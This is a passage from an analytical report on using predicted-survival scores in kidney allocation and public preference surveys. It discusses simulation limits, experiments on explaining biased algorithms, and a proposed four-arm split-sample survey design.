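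The simulations also showed that the original points scale for blood type could reduce access for people with type B, so the committee revised it. The committee had considered matching kidneys and patients by expected longevity across the whole range of scores. In the simulations, this lowered transplant rates for candidates aged 35 to 50 and raised graft failure among older recipients. Public comments were mixed, and the committee kept the existing rule, which matches only the top fifth of kidneys with the top fifth of candidates.

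Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then built a tool that works backwards from the outcomes committee members want, searching tens of thousands of policies for weights that would produce them. But many of the outcomes the members chose referred to the existing policy. For example, medical urgency was to keep a priority "similar to current policy", and racial, gender and geographic disparities could be no worse than they already were. An old disparity can therefore remain as an acceptable baseline even if every prediction is perfect.

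The simulations depend on past acceptance behaviour. Larkin and White state that the simulations hold it constant across policies and can't predict how it will change. Pivo and colleagues made the simulator much faster but used the same underlying model. For a later round, Weaver, Wood and Pyke (2024) built and compared nine sets of models in *KIPA2024_01 Simulation Analysis Report*, using data from March 2020 to March 2023. They chose the set that best reproduced what happened to kidneys in those years. No set reproduced the pancreas data well, and they advised the pancreas committee to use other methods.

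A simulator that closely matches history describes the old system well, but that match can't show how surgeons will behave under a new one. During those three years the KDPI still penalised kidneys from Black donors, which may have affected which offers surgeons accepted. ASN, the professional society for US kidney specialists, says that strict performance standards can make transplant programmes cautious about accepting kidneys. If OPTN relaxed the standards, programmes might accept kidneys that the simulator predicts they would refuse.

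Behaviour may already have changed in lung allocation. HRSA (2026) reports that out-of-sequence lung allocations increased after continuous distribution began in 2023, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the new score caused the increase. Out-of-sequence allocation also interrupted the kidney plan. The federal directive on it came on February 21, 2025 (OPTN, 2025), and HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had fixed the problem.

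Designers can use the process as a model for showing people the consequences of their priorities, but it did not test how seeing those consequences affects the priorities. The values exercise and the simulations involved different people, and no second committee set weights without the simulations.

### Showing several defensible scores

A survey can show two or three figures from different reasonable methods, so that respondents can see that the number depends on choices somebody made. A single precise figure can look like a fact about the patient. Showing several also lets the survey's designer check whether respondents' answers depend on which figure they believe.

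Reasonable methods often disagree, as the two admissions models did, but no officer in that experiment saw both scores for an applicant. Weaver's group likewise picked one of nine sets of models. Committee members could have seen results from several of the better sets, which would have shown them where their conclusions depended on the choice of set.

The scores shown to people should reflect different referral policies as well as different statistical methods. Two models fitted to the old referral records might predict 83% and 84% for group B, and their agreement would make the figure look more reliable although both are far below 90%. For the patient from group B, a survey could instead show 83% under the old referral rates, 85.5% if doctors refer 55% of each group early, and 87% to 90% if they refer everyone early.

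Showing respondents several scores makes their task harder, and tired respondents may ignore all the scores or pick the one that supports the choice they already prefer. Somebody also has to decide which scores are defensible, and an organisation could add a weak one to make the score it favours look moderate.

### Telling people how the score was made

Experimental evidence is discouraging about explanation as a remedy. The idea is to tell respondents that the 83% comes from years of late referral, so that they can decide for themselves whether to hold it against the patient.

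In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, 716 Americans read about a company whose hiring algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White applicants. Some also read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, and others that it would therefore repeat any bias in those decisions. These explanations made people more likely to believe that algorithms perpetuate bias, but had no significant effect on how fair or trustworthy they considered the company's algorithm.

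The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Among people who read nothing about the history of discrimination, the fuller explanation lowered ratings of the scores' fairness by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.56 to 0.23). Ratings were already low, averaging −1.41, so they had limited room to fall. All participants also knew that the algorithm discriminated. An explanation might tell much more to survey respondents who see only "83%" and don't know that anything is wrong.

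Half of the participants had first read two paragraphs about racial discrimination in hiring. This had no effect on average, but White participants rated the algorithm's scores as less fair by about 0.3 points, while everyone else rated them as fairer by about 0.4. The researchers suggest that a reminder of human prejudice may make an algorithm look better by comparison, even one that discriminates. A survey that explains past injustice could therefore increase trust in the score among some of the people harmed by that injustice.

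The two experiments on affirmative algorithms by Lima and colleagues provide a second null result. Some participants read that companies or courts had long discriminated against certain groups, and others did not. This information had no significant effect on participants' opinions of any type of algorithm. The experiments tested only the effect of historical context, because every participant read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions. The main analysis doesn't report whether the context affected White participants differently from others.

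Warnings attached to risk scores have had similarly weak effects on decisions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows judges to see COMPAS scores at sentencing only with written warnings about the scores' limitations. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested such warnings on lay Americans in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, so measuring only beliefs would have made the warnings look effective.

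More specific information may work better. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti found that people's reactions to discrimination against their own group depended on where the bias came from, and participants in the Airbnb experiments noticed bias after a warning about a particular kind. To know what to do with a figure of 83%, a respondent needs a statement like "Doctors referred this group late, and we estimate 87% to 90% with early referral" rather than "Algorithms can be biased." Disclosure takes little effort and respondents are entitled to it, but designers shouldn't rely on it to cancel the effect of a misleading number.

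### A split-sample protocol

No single remedy is enough, but a survey can compare several. Suppose an organisation recruits 1,600 people and randomly assigns them to four groups of 400. Every group sees the same 30 pairs of patients with the same verifiable facts, and only the other information on the screen differs between groups.

| Sample | Additional information |
| --- | --- |
| Facts only | None |
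| Fitted score | Survival under the old policy, such as 88% and 83% |
| Policy-conditional | Survival under a named new policy, such as 90% and 90% |
| Explained score | The fitted score, with the reason for the gap |

In each sample, 300 people choose who should get the kidney and can flip a coin if undecided. The other 100 estimate each patient's chance of survival and make no choices. The choosers give their own estimates only after their last choice. The analyst can then measure beliefs separately from choices.

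Two weeks later, the choosers answer some of the same pairs again with the same display, to check for random changes, and then judge new pairs without predictions, to check for lasting effects. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) also collected kidney choices over two weeks. Its models of individuals predicted choices better than a model of the whole group did, so the analyst should fit each person's weights before combining them.

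With 300 choosers in each sample, the difference between two samples on a single pair has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Estimates that use all 30 pairs will be more precise. Comparing the facts-only and policy-conditional samples shows how seeing a prediction affects people's choices. Comparing the policy-conditional and fitted-score samples shows how much the old referral pattern adds, since the two displays differ only in their numbers.

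The organisation should then report each sample's weights separately. Suppose that, after allowing for beliefs, the facts-only sample treats a year of waiting as worth 2 percentage points of survival, and the fitted-score sample treats it as worth 1. Patient A has waited four years longer than patient B, but B's chance of survival is 6 points higher. The first set of weights puts A ahead by 2 points (8 − 6), and the second puts B ahead by 2 (6 − 4). Pooling the samples would give 1.5 points per year and a tie, which neither sample supports. If officials see both sets, they have to say which one they are using and why.

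An organisation running the survey could choose the display most likely to produce the answer it wants. A hospital that wants priority for patients with the best prognosis could show only the fitted score, and a patients' group that wants priority for time spent waiting could leave predictions out. Both could truthfully report what the public told them. To make this harder, the organisation should publish all four displays and its analysis plan before recruiting anyone, and commit to releasing the results from every sample.
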